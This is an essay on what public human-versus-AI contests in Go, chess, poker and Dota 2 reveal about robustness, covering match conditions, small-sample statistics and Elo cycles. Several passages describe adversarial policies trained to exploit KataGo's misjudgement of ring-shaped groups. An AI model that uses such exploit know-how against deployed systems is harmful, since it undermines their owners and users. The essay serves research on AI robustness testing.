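# What public human-versus-AI contests show about robustness and what they conceal

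## The headline matches and what robustness means

A human-versus-AI contest is a public match, under agreed rules, between a strong human player and a program or robot. A machine that wins may not have mastered the task, though readers tend to conclude that it has. In the board game Go, programs that beat the best human players lose to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

The clearest case is KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat it. That program won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo running at a setting the researchers estimate to be much stronger than the best human professionals. Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, then played the second program himself and won both recorded games, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games*,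 the team's page of game records. Two games are a small sample, and the program chose its moves assuming its opponent would reply as KataGo does, which may have handicapped it against a person. But novices also beat it during the month the team ran it on a public Go server.

### The contests

Machines have won most of the famous matches. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games. AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. In 2017 Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals at StarCraft II, a video game about building and commanding armies, in matches broadcast in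 January 2019. That April, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2, controlling all five characters on its team. In August 2020 a program from the small company Heron Systems beat an F-16 pilot in simulated air combat at the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

The latest matches took place in 2026. Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, had beaten elite players in April 2025, and it won matches against ranked professionals between February and April 2026, according to the company's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). In July 2026 the top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, playing with a two-stone head start, came from behind to beat KataGo two games to one, as Seoul Shinmun reported in *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026).

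### How a game-playing program chooses a move

An agent is the program or robot that makes the decisions, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. In KataGo, the policy comes from a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes a board position and some recent moves as input. Its outputs include a probability for each possible next move and a value estimate, which is the estimated chance of winning from that position.

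A new network starts with random weights and plays terribly. It improves through self-play, in which the program plays many games against copies of itself and a training procedure adjusts the weights after each batch. The adjustments shift the value estimate towards the actual results of those games, and the move probabilities towards the moves the program chose after looking ahead, which are usually better than the network's first guesses. Better first guesses then improve the next round of looking ahead. This training requires the rules and a lot of computing, but no examples of good play. By the time Wang and colleagues attacked it, KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100, a graphics processor common in AI research.

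Looking ahead goes by the name of tree search. The current position is the root of a tree, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each reply branches again. The full tree of a Go game is far too big to examine, so the program grows a small part of it, one position at a time, and has to decide at each step which branch to follow. On its own turns KataGo follows the move with the highest score on a formula that Wang and colleagues set out:

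V + α · P · √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

Here V is the average value estimate of the positions examined beyond that move, and P is the probability the policy gives the move. N is the number of positions in the tree from the current one onwards, n is the number beyond the move, and α is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose α is 1 and N is 101, so that the square root is 10. A move with a value of 0.60, a probability of 0.5 and 60 positions beyond it scores about 0.68. Another move with a value of 0.50, a probability of 0.3 and 15 positions beyond it scores about 0.69, so the search explores that move next. On the opponent's turns, the search does the same calculation from the opponent's side. When the budget runs out, the program favours the move with the largest branch.

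Go programmers measure that budget in visits, the number of positions examined per move. More visits make a program stronger. With no search at all, the network that Wang and colleagues attacked plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits for a later KataGo network. Ten million visits are possible but take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search also catches more mistakes, but it relies on the same network for its probabilities and values, so a position that the network badly misjudges can mislead the search too.

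Other systems in the list were built differently. Deep Blue searched with an evaluation formula that its engineers had largely designed by hand. Libratus used counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that plays a game repeatedly and shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better. AlphaStar trained against a population of agents instead of only its current self. Ace's policy is a network of about 4.5 million weights that acts without searching a tree. Sony AI trained it in a physics simulator by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for good outcomes.

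### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 points where the lines of a 19-by-19 grid cross. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the whole group and removes it from the board, so losing a large group can decide a game in a single move.

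A group of stones that encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, cannot be captured. The opponent would have to fill both eyes, and cannot legally or usefully fill either one while the other stays open. Much of the skill in Go is seeing early which groups can make two eyes or connect to a group that has them. The attack on KataGo exploits a failure of this judgement, in which the program treats a large ring-shaped group of its own stones as safe when it is about to be captured.

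The aim of Go is to control territory, the empty points that a player's stones surround. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree which of the remaining stones could not avoid capture and remove them before counting. Programs need a more mechanical method, and Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp–Taylor rules, which score the final board automatically by counting a player's stones as well as the empty points they surround. Under such rules, a doomed but uncaptured stone can still affect the score. White also receives extra points to make up for moving second, 6.5 in those games.

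When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin's two stones were worth a lead of about 17 points before play began. Wang and colleagues write that a human professional given nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

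### Average case and worst case

Average-case performance is how well a system does against the opponents or inputs it normally meets. Worst-case performance is how well it does against the opponent or input that suits it least. Suppose a program faces 100 opponents equally often, beats 99 of them in 99 per cent of games, and beats the last in 3 per cent. Its average win rate is 98 per cent, but its worst-case win rate is 3 per cent.

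Which figure matters depends on how opponents are chosen. If they arrive more or less at random, the 98 per cent is a fair forecast. An adversary who wants the program to lose, and who knows about the hundredth opponent, will send that one every time, which makes the average useless as a forecast. A tournament against strong professionals comes closer to the worst case than casual games do, because professionals play to win and look for weaknesses as they go. But they are still a sample of people who learned Go by playing other people, and they mostly try to play well in general.

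Robustness means good worst-case performance, but the worst case depends on which opponents are included. Go has about 10 to the power of 172 possible states, and perfect play is out of reach, so every Go program has weaknesses that an attacker with unlimited time could find. No Go program is therefore robust against every opponent, although nearly all are robust against some. To be useful, a claim of robustness must include the kind of opponent, the opponent's access to the program, and the resources the opponent can use.

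A player in a public match can watch the system's moves and perhaps study some earlier games. An attacker with a copy of the program can do much more, such as testing millions of positions in private. Wang and colleagues assumed gray-box access, meaning that their attacker could run the network on any input but could not see its weights. They also assumed a fixed policy, so the target learned nothing from its defeats. That assumption fits a downloaded program well, but it fits less well for a system whose owners watch for trouble and retrain it.

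The amount of computing an attack uses matters because, with enough of it, an attacker could beat almost any system without exposing a particular weakness. For example, an attacker could train KataGo for longer than its developers did and win by playing better Go. Wang and colleagues therefore reported computing time alongside win rate. Their attack used only about 14 per cent of the computing that had gone into KataGo, but that is still far more than a hobbyist would have.

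Tseng and colleagues turned these considerations into three definitions that a tester can apply. An agent is human-robust if nobody can induce it to make a game-losing blunder that a human would not make. It has high training-compute robustness if training an adversary to defeat it takes a large amount of computing. It has high inference-compute robustness if it can overcome its vulnerabilities efficiently by computing more during play, for instance with extra visits. The researchers call this last definition more speculative. An agent could meet the second definition and still fail the first, if training the adversary took a great deal of computing but the resulting attack was one a beginner would spot. That may be tolerable in a game, but it is less so where one attacker can do the computing once and publish the method.

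### Three claims a win may be taken to prove

A match score is most directly evidence that the system was more skilled than the opponents it faced under the conditions of that match. Even this modest claim needs support beyond the score, since the conditions can favour one side and a handful of games can mislead.

A bolder claim is that the system is more skilled than all people. This generalizes from the players it faced to those it did not, and the generalization can be wrong. Ace beat Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, who afterwards told Sony AI that the robot might rank in the top ten among women but only around fiftieth among men. The bolder claim has better support in Go. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and the later program KataGo is stronger.

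Safety depends on a different claim, that the system will hold up against someone trying to exploit it. Being more skilled than every human does not guarantee this, as KataGo shows. KataGo beats professionals but loses to a program that amateurs beat, and the professionals would easily beat those amateurs. Results that form a circle like this are called non-transitive, and no single ranking of skill can represent them.

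Still, a win could be decent evidence of robustness without guaranteeing it, and there are respectable reasons to expect that it is. Wang and colleagues chose Go partly because every game is already a contest with an adversary, so average-case strength should indicate something about the worst case. They also note that self-play should remove the weaknesses that are easy to find, since a copy of the program would stumble on them and training would then correct them. Tseng and colleagues add that an attacker in Go can only place a stone on a legal point or pass, and so has much less freedom than a chatbot user, who can type anything.

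However, many enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool after its developer released it in 2019, apparently without noticing these weaknesses. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited them until the researchers trained a program to look for them. KataGo is one program in one game, and the researchers allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. How well a system's superior skill against its usual opponents predicts its resistance to one who sets out to make it fail is an empirical question. It applies to chess computers and AI fighter pilots as much as to Go programs.

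## Check the conditions of the match

When Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in July 2026, reporters called it the first time a human had won a series against the engine. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, was typical in leaving out the two handicap stones. Someone who read only that headline could reasonably conclude that people had caught up with Go programs, though Shin himself does not think so.

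Eight questions cover most of the terms that affect how to read a score:

- Did the two sides play the full game on even terms, or did the rules include a handicap or leave out parts of the game? OpenAI Five's Dota 2 matches, for example, allowed only a small selection of the game's characters.
- How much thinking time did each side have, and could it use its opponent's time as well?
- What hardware did the program run on, which version was it, and with what settings?
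- What could each side see and do? In its first matches AlphaStar took in the whole visible map at once through a software interface, while the professionals had to move a camera around it. The programs at the AlphaDogfight Trials received their opponent's exact position.
- How far could each side study the other beforehand?
- Did the developers freeze the system for the whole match, or could they change it between games?
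- Who chose the opponent and the format, and what did they stand to gain?
- Could the loser, or anybody else, play the same system again?

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists six ways a person and a program can be evenly matched: what they perceive, how they act, how much experience they have, what they know about the game, how much computing they can use, and what they know about the rest of the world. It concludes that only a machine essentially equivalent to a human could compete with one on completely fair terms. That seems right, so calling a particular match unfair is a weak objection. A better objection is that a condition helped produce the result and the reported claim ignores it.

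### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The match marked ten years since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. *2점 깔고 도전합니다* (2026), a preview on the Korean news site Insight, reports that a proposal for Shin to play AlphaGo itself failed in April 2026 because Google opposed it. The Hankyung media group staged a match against KataGo instead, and Shin chose a two-stone handicap. He said that beating AI on even terms was now impossible, that three stones would probably favour him, and that two seemed worth trying. So Shin set the most important condition himself, at a level where he thought he had a chance.

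A handicap depends on the points White gets for moving second as well as the number of stones. Against Shin, KataGo played White and got only half a point instead of the usual seven or so. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told this to the game designer Frank Lantz, who reports it in *go lives*, and put Shin's total starting advantage at about 18 points. When Lee Sedol played a handicap match against another program in December 2019, the program kept its points for moving second, so his handicap was smaller than it looked (Smith, 2019, *Human vs AI handicap go*). Lee won the first game and lost the second.

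The value of an 18-point lead depends on who holds it. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (Hong Kong Economic Journal, 2026) put Shin's chance of winning at 99 per cent at the start of game 3. That figure is presumably a program's estimate, which would assume that both sides play about as well as the program from then on, and professionals do not. According to Morse, the program FineArt wins roughly 90 per cent of its casual online games against professionals at the same two-stone handicap. Shin said after game 1 that he had never beaten AI with two stones in practice, only with three (Yangcheng Evening News, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026).

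The FineArt games allow each player a minute a move. In the match, Shin had five hours a game, then 30 seconds a move in overtime. KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds and could not compute while Shin was thinking. Game 2 lasted about four hours and 50 minutes. KataGo played about 150 moves, so it used at most 50 minutes, and its computer was idle for roughly four hours. Had KataGo been allowed to search during Shin's turns, some of that search would have been wasted, since a program can only guess at its opponent's next move, but some of it would have helped.

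KataGo ran on four RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards that went on sale in 2020. That is modest hardware for 2026, but 20 seconds on four of them still allows far more than the 64 visits needed for superhuman play. According to Morse, hobbyists who followed game 2 at home with more computing power and longer thinking times found different moves for KataGo, so the limits may have weakened its play. The match reports focus on the graphics cards and the time limits, but the number of visits and the version of the network would be more informative.

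The settings may have mattered more than the hardware. KataGo has a mode for handicap games, which its developers trained by playing a copy that examined many positions against one that examined few. In this mode, the program plays for complications that a weaker opponent is likely to get wrong. Morse says that the mode was off for this match and that it might have won game 2 for KataGo. Shin explained his success to the Korea Economic Daily by saying that AI is "too perfect" and does not gamble when it falls behind, according to Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, an unsigned commentary. The handicap mode is designed to take such gambles, so the weakness Shin described may come from the settings rather than from KataGo in general.

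Shin had studied his opponent for years, whereas KataGo had no information about him. Insight describes KataGo as the program that Korean professionals use most in training. According to Yangcheng Evening News, Shin spends more than ten hours a day with AI, and his moves match its recommendations 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with a professional average of 28.5 per cent. He could also prepare openings against KataGo at home, and its search does not account for an opponent who has memorised its answers.

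The match reports do not show whether KataGo stayed the same throughout. Its third move in game 1 was so strange that Morse at first took it as a sign that the handicap mode was on. He considers the move extremely unlikely with the mode off. KataGo also opened game 3 differently from the first two games. Its search includes a little randomness, so neither fact proves that anyone changed the settings.

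### The three games

Shin planned to keep his lead by avoiding fights, in which each side's stones threaten to capture the other's. Morse thinks that Shin was the better calculator in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage lies in judging which of several complicated outcomes is best. Whether the machine's advantage is in calculation or judgement, a simpler position gives the human fewer chances to go wrong. Fights also put the human at a psychological disadvantage. Yangcheng Evening News observed that when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its human opponent tends to assume that it already has an answer.

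The plan failed in game 1, on 17 July. Shin said KataGo's strange third move had made his preparation useless and he had felt like asking for a restart. He played cautiously while his lead shrank. After a slip at move 90, he had to capture White's stones in the centre, but the attack failed. The rules let a player resign only when at least 30 points behind or after losing a large group, so Shin played on until KataGo captured his stones in the lower left.

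In game 2, on 19 July, Shin steered play into a long opening sequence he had memorized, which filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. A fight broke out in the middle game anyway, and at one point Shin thought he was losing, but he survived and won by 4.5 points. Game 3, on 21 July, went much more as he had intended, with no heavy fighting, and he won by 11.5 points after 221 moves. Seoul Shinmun credited his strategy of avoiding battles and building territory.

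The margin in a handicap game is an unreliable guide to how close an even game would be. If Shin began game 3 about 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, KataGo outplayed him by only about seven points. Morse did this subtraction, which implies that Shin could have kept the game close with no advantage except the first move, but said he did not believe it. A player with a big lead gives up points on purpose to keep the game simple, so Shin could perhaps have lost fewer than seven. But in an even game he would have had no lead to give up, and would have had to enter the kind of fight that lost him game 1.

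The match did not test the weakness that Wang and colleagues found. Morse says that the attack on ring-shaped groups had no part in Shin's wins. He also thinks that Shin could have tried it, which suggests that no rule forbade it. The match reports don't mention a ban or whether such a group formed. KataGo's developers have since trained it on these positions. Its creator, David Wu, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that it now judges the vast majority of them correctly.

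Shin had a financial reason to try anything legal, since he earned 50 million won for each win and a car for winning two games. He apparently did not try the attack, which is weak evidence that he expected it to fail or thought it would spoil the occasion. Morse calls the idea "lame", because people wanted to see Shin play KataGo "for real". That attitude is sensible for a sporting event, but it means that a strong player with years of access to the program used it mainly to learn good Go, not to look for failures.

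### Kasparov against Deep Blue

Most of the conditions in Shin's match helped the human, but several conditions of Kasparov's match against Deep Blue in New York in May 1997 helped the machine. IBM built Deep Blue and also staged and financed the match. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in 1996, but IBM had since rebuilt it and refused him access to the new version's practice games. IBM's team, which included grandmasters, could study games from his whole career.

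Kasparov won the first game. He resigned the second, though analysts soon concluded he could have drawn it. Some of Deep Blue's moves had surprised him so much that he suspected a person of intervening, which IBM denied. He asked for the logs, the computer's record of its calculations. IBM refused at the time but later published them online. Three draws followed, and Deep Blue then won the sixth game in 19 moves to take the match 3½ to 2½.

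The rules also let IBM's team change the program between games. Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster on the team, told the magazine *New in Chess* in 2009 that they had added the decisive knight sacrifice of game 6 to Deep Blue's opening library that morning. Human champions also prepare with assistants between games, so the rule was not obviously unfair. But the score measures the performance of the program together with the experts who kept adjusting it. A user who receives only the program should not expect the same performance.

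Kasparov asked for a rematch, but IBM declined and retired the machine. This weakens any claim about robustness more than the other conditions of the match do. Kasparov had tried to exploit Deep Blue by choosing unusual openings that he hoped a computer would handle badly, but he had no copy to test them on and could only try them in the match. With a few months of private practice, he might have found a reliable way to win or established that there was none within his reach. Later chess programs have far surpassed human players, so machine superiority at chess does not depend on the 1997 result. But it remains unknown how well Deep Blue would have held up against an opponent who had practiced against it.

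### Lee Sedol against AlphaGo

The 2016 match in Seoul looks fairer on paper. Lee and AlphaGo played even games, with two hours of thinking time each and then overtime. Lee's main disadvantage was knowing so little about his opponent. In *8 years later*, Lee writes that he expected an easy victory and took the match for a casual experiment. The public evidence gave him some reason to expect an easy win. DeepMind had published AlphaGo's five formal games from October 2015 against the European champion, Fan Hui, a much weaker professional than Lee. But the program improved a great deal over the next five months, and Lee could not practise against it.

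AlphaGo won the match by taking the first three games, but the format required all five to be played. In game 4, Lee's 78th move wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre of the board. DeepMind later said that AlphaGo had assigned a probability of about one in 10,000 to a human playing that move. AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that the program's estimate of its chance of winning was still around 70 per cent at that move and fell sharply only at about move 87. AlphaGo then made a series of elementary errors and resigned. Such errors are typical of a program that maximises its chance of winning, because once every sound move appears to lose, a move that works only if the opponent blunders scores as well as any other.

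Professionals later concluded that the wedge should have failed against the best replies. If so, Lee won because AlphaGo evaluated the position wrongly and its search did not correct the error in time. Wang and colleagues later produced a similar failure in KataGo, but they could repeat theirs. Lee lost game 5 and never played another official game against AlphaGo, so nobody could establish whether he had found a repeatable weakness or just played one brilliant move.

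The public saw the failure in game 4 only because a minor format rule kept the match going after the program had won the first three games. DeepMind's next version won 60 online games without a loss and beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. Those results show that the newer program was very strong, but not whether the 2016 program had other weaknesses like the one in game 4. DeepMind did not release either version for outsiders to test.

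### Why restrict a match at all?

A good match can have restrictions. If Shin is right about even games, an unrestricted match would probably have ended 3–0 to KataGo and shown almost nothing about the size of the gap. Organisers can measure the gap by adjusting a handicap until the two sides win about equally often. The handicap at that point is an estimate of the difference in strength. Go players have long used handicaps in this way to compare people.

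Restrictions can also isolate one skill. A person placed KataGo's stones on the board, so the match tested its choice of moves and not its ability to see or handle objects. A limit on computation makes a machine's success depend less on examining more positions and more on the quality of its judgement. Such restrictions are useful for studying one ability, but the result can mislead when somebody applies it to a setting that also requires the abilities that were excluded.

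The terms of Shin's match may change next time. He said in Edaily's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다* (2026) that he would like to try again under less favourable conditions. Morse has heard that the sponsors want to hold the match every year, and that they may keep the two stones but switch on the handicap mode and let KataGo compute during Shin's turns. If they make both changes at once and Shin loses, nobody will be able to tell from the score which change mattered. People would learn more about KataGo if the sponsors made one change a year, though it would take longer.

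## Work out what the score supports

Even on fair terms, most of the famous matches were very short. AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played five games, and OpenAI Five beat OG, the Dota 2 champions, in two. A short match is a small sample of the games the two sides could have played, so its score is consistent with a wide range of win rates.

### Intervals for a short match

Suppose a system has the same chance, w, of winning every game, and no game affects the next. Its chance of winning five out of five is w⁵. An evenly matched system that wins half its games will therefore win 5–0 in 1 of every 32 five-game matches, on average.

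A confidence interval contains the values of w that are reasonably compatible with the score. The Clopper–Pearson method excludes a value if it gives a less than 2.5 per cent chance of a score at least as good as the actual one, or a less than 2.5 per cent chance of a score at least as bad. After a 5–0 win, the lower limit is the value at which w⁵ equals 0.025, which is about 48 per cent, and the upper limit is 100 per cent. Over many matches, intervals calculated this way contain the true value at least 95 per cent of the time.

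| Contest | System's wins–losses | 95% interval for its chance of winning a game |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo v Shin Jin-seo, two-stone handicap | 1–2 | 1% to 91% |
| OpenAI Five v OG | 2–0 | 16% to 100% |
| AlphaGo v Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 28% to 99% |
| Heron Systems v F-16 pilot, simulated | 5–0 | 48% to 100% |
| ELF OpenGo v four professionals | 20–0 | 83% to 100% |
| AlphaGo's successor, online games | 60–0 | 94% to 100% |

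The score alone does not rule out that Lee was a stronger player than AlphaGo. People who are sure AlphaGo was stronger are relying on other evidence, such as the quality of its moves.

Many published error bars come from a simpler formula, w ± 1.96 × √(w(1 − w)/n), where w is now the share of games won and n is the number of games. It fails badly on short matches. After a 5–0 win, it gives an interval of zero width at 100 per cent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated data with known true values. Even with 100 results, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. The paper is about language-model tests, but the arithmetic is the same for games. The researchers also consider Clopper–Pearson too cautious and recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which would raise the lower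 limit for a 5–0 win from 48 to 57 per cent. With either method, five games cannot distinguish a slight favourite from a near-certain winner.

### Long unbeaten runs

Even if a system has never lost, we can estimate how high its loss rate could be. If the loss rate is q, the chance of no losses in n games is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives an upper limit for q of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small medical trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. For long runs, the limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

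The rule gives a maximum loss rate of 15 per cent for ELF OpenGo's 20 straight wins, and the exact formula gives 14 per cent. The table implies 17 per cent because its method splits the 5 per cent between the two ends of the interval. For the 60 online wins, the limit is 5 per cent. A system would have to win 299 games in a row to support a claim that it loses fewer than one in 100. For fewer than one in 1,000, it would have to win about 3,000, far more than any champion is likely to play.

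The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for harm when a trial reports finding none. The equivalent question for a game is whether the opponents were looking for ways to make the system fail. The number of different opponents also matters. ELF OpenGo's 20 games involved only four people, and if one of them had no idea how to beat it, that person's fifth game added little to the first four.

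### What counts as a game, and whether games are independent

OpenAI had a much larger sample from the Arena, a four-day event in April 2019 in which the public could play against OpenAI Five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), its paper on the system, explains that the win over OG indicated great skill but did not prove that the system could handle everything the human community might try. OpenAI Five played 7,257 Arena games against 3,193 teams, winning 7,215 and losing 42, a loss rate of 0.58 per cent with an interval of about 0.4 to 0.8.

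However, 3,140 of the wins were games that the human team abandoned, in some cases before play had begun. OpenAI counted these as wins because people often leave a game they are losing. That is reasonable when a team quits after losing badly for 30 minutes, but a team that left after seeing which characters it would face tested the system very little. Without the abandoned games, the system lost 42 out of 4,117, or 1.0 per cent, with an interval of about 0.7 to 1.4. Whether to count abandoned games therefore affects the estimated loss rate at least as much as sampling error does. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* mixes the two counts by pairing the 4,075 completed wins with the 99.4 per cent win rate, which includes abandoned games.

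Both intervals assume that games are independent and have the same chance of a loss. The Arena results contradict this. One team had ten of the 42 human wins, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), and ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that it won them in a row with a single consistent strategy. If the AI had an independent 1.0 per cent chance of losing each game, its chance of losing any given ten games in a row would have been about 1 in 10²⁰. The team had evidently found a strategy that worked, and after a few wins its next result was much easier to predict than the overall rate implies.

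The usual correction treats results from the same source as a cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a sliding scale, from counting each result separately when results within a cluster are unrelated to counting the whole cluster as one observation when they always agree. In the Arena the clusters are teams, so the effective sample size may be closer to the 3,193 teams than to the 7,257 games. Twenty-nine teams, or 0.9 per cent, won at least once, although the average team played only 2.3 games and so had little chance to learn from its defeats. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24 per cent of their games. That figure probably overstates how good they were, because these teams were selected for winning, and a team that won its only game would count as 100 per cent.

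### An average over whoever turned up

A bigger sample narrows the interval, and adjusting for clustering corrects its width, but neither changes the quantity being estimated. Humans first won in the Arena after 459 games, according to GamesBeat. Someone applying the rule of three to that opening run would have put the loss rate below about 0.65 per cent. The final rate was 0.58 per cent, within that bound, yet the same system lost ten times in a row to one team.

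There is no contradiction here, because a win rate is an average over opponents:

W = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + p₃w₃ + …

Each p is the share of games against one kind of opponent, and each w is the system's chance of beating that kind. W is average-case performance. Robustness depends on the smallest w among the kinds of opponent the claim covers, and that w can have almost no effect on W if its p is small.

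For example, suppose that one opponent in 200 knows a trick that beats the system 90 per cent of the time, while everyone else wins 0.1 per cent of games. Then

W = (1/200 × 0.10) + (199/200 × 0.999) ≈ 0.9945

The system wins about 99.45 per cent of its games, almost the same as OpenAI Five did, but only 10 per cent against opponents who know the trick. It would normally go unbeaten in 20 games, since there is a 90 per cent chance that none of 20 random opponents knows it. Playing a million games would give a very precise estimate of the overall win rate and make the system look even more dependable. But if somebody posted the trick online and half of all opponents learned it, the win rate would fall to 55 per cent without any change to the system.

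In 10,000 games, this system would lose about 45 times to the few opponents who know the trick and about ten times to everyone else. The total hides this problem, which a breakdown by opponent would reveal at once. Anyone judging a large public trial should therefore ask who beat the system and how often those people won when they played it again.

A breakdown can only include opponents who took part. After the Arena, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, using the final version of its code and about a fifth of the original computing. OpenAI Five had won 99.4 per cent of its games against the public, but it won less than 2 per cent against Rerun, an opponent that nobody in the Arena could have fielded. Rerun was probably just a better player, so its success does not reveal a peculiar weakness in OpenAI Five.

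### Elo ratings and cycles

Where many players meet each other, organisers often summarise the results with Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo developed for chess. Each player has one number, R, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Players with equal ratings each have a predicted 50 per cent chance of winning. A 200-point lead raises that to 76 per cent, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91 per cent. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (result − prediction), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant such as 32. If K is 32, a player who is 400 points ahead gains about three points for a win and loses about 29 for a defeat.

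Elo ratings have the same weakness as win rates. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that the ratings settle where each player's predicted total of wins matches the actual total. That total can be right even when the predictions for particular opponents are badly wrong. The paper also points out that adding many copies of an opponent an agent beats inflates the agent's rating.

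When results form a cycle, Elo ratings must predict some of them wrongly. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must be rated above B and B above C. A is then rated above C, so Elo predicts that A will usually beat C. If C usually beats A, no set of ratings can fit all three results. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves get the same rating, so Elo predicts a 50 per cent chance for contests whose outcome is certain.

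Cycles also occur in Go. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with two early variants of AlphaGo, one using its value network and the other its policy network, and an older program called Zen:

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value variant v policy variant | 70% | 41% |
| Policy variant v Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen v value variant | 60% | 42% |

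Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while a modified version that gives each player extra numbers predicts all three correctly.

*On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo can go wrong in some simple games even without a cycle. However, *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that Elo often predicts real games better than more complicated models, because most players have met too few opponents for those models to learn much. With plenty of games per player, the complicated models do better. So a high rating is good evidence of how a system will do against its usual opponents, but weak evidence of how it will do against a newcomer who has prepared specifically to play it.

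### Do cycles disappear at the top?

A defender of ratings could accept all this and reply that cycles occur mostly in mediocre play. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes something close to this. It arranges every possible strategy in a game by height according to general strength, with the width at each height representing the number of cycles, and argues that games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top. The middle is wide because moderately skilled players have many styles that beat some opponents and lose to others. The top is narrow because the strongest players are skilled enough to beat nearly any style.

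Part of the argument is a proof that cycles can be enormous. In Go, two programs could use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table. The table can contain any pattern of results, so Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody trying to win would play this way, and Czarnecki and colleagues place such strategies in the wide middle. The proof shows that the middle is wide, but not that the top is narrow.

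Their evidence for this comes from experiments with nine games. In most of them, they generated about 1,000 agents per game by running standard search programs at different depths and with different random seeds, then had the agents play one another. The cycles did shrink as the agents got stronger. But the Go experiment used a three-by-three board, and the agents were a sample of ordinary game-playing programs, plus some that tried to lose. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, found the same pattern in records of more than a billion online games between humans. Cycles were most common at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, where most of the players are, and faded at higher ratings.

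In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) prove that any two-player game of this type can be separated into a part that ratings capture and a part made of cycles. They add that a limited set of players cannot reveal how large the cyclic part is. Someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better. Similarly, an agent that looks dominant may belong to a cycle and lose to an opponent it has not yet faced.

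In Go, Wang and colleagues produced a program that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. They present this as evidence against the expectation that results at KataGo's level would be mostly transitive, meaning that a program that beats KataGo would usually also beat the players KataGo beats.

The result refutes the strictest version of the spinning top, in which every strategy at one level beats every strategy below it. In that version all the members of a cycle must share a level, so KataGo would be on the same level as amateurs. Czarnecki and colleagues also offer a looser version, in which a higher group only has to do better than a lower one as a whole. That version can still hold, and cycles may well be rare among strong players who are trying to play well. But an attacker needs only one cycle, and can look for it among strategies that no sensible player would use. The rarity of cycles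 in tournament records is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe from attack.

### Level in play, far apart under attack

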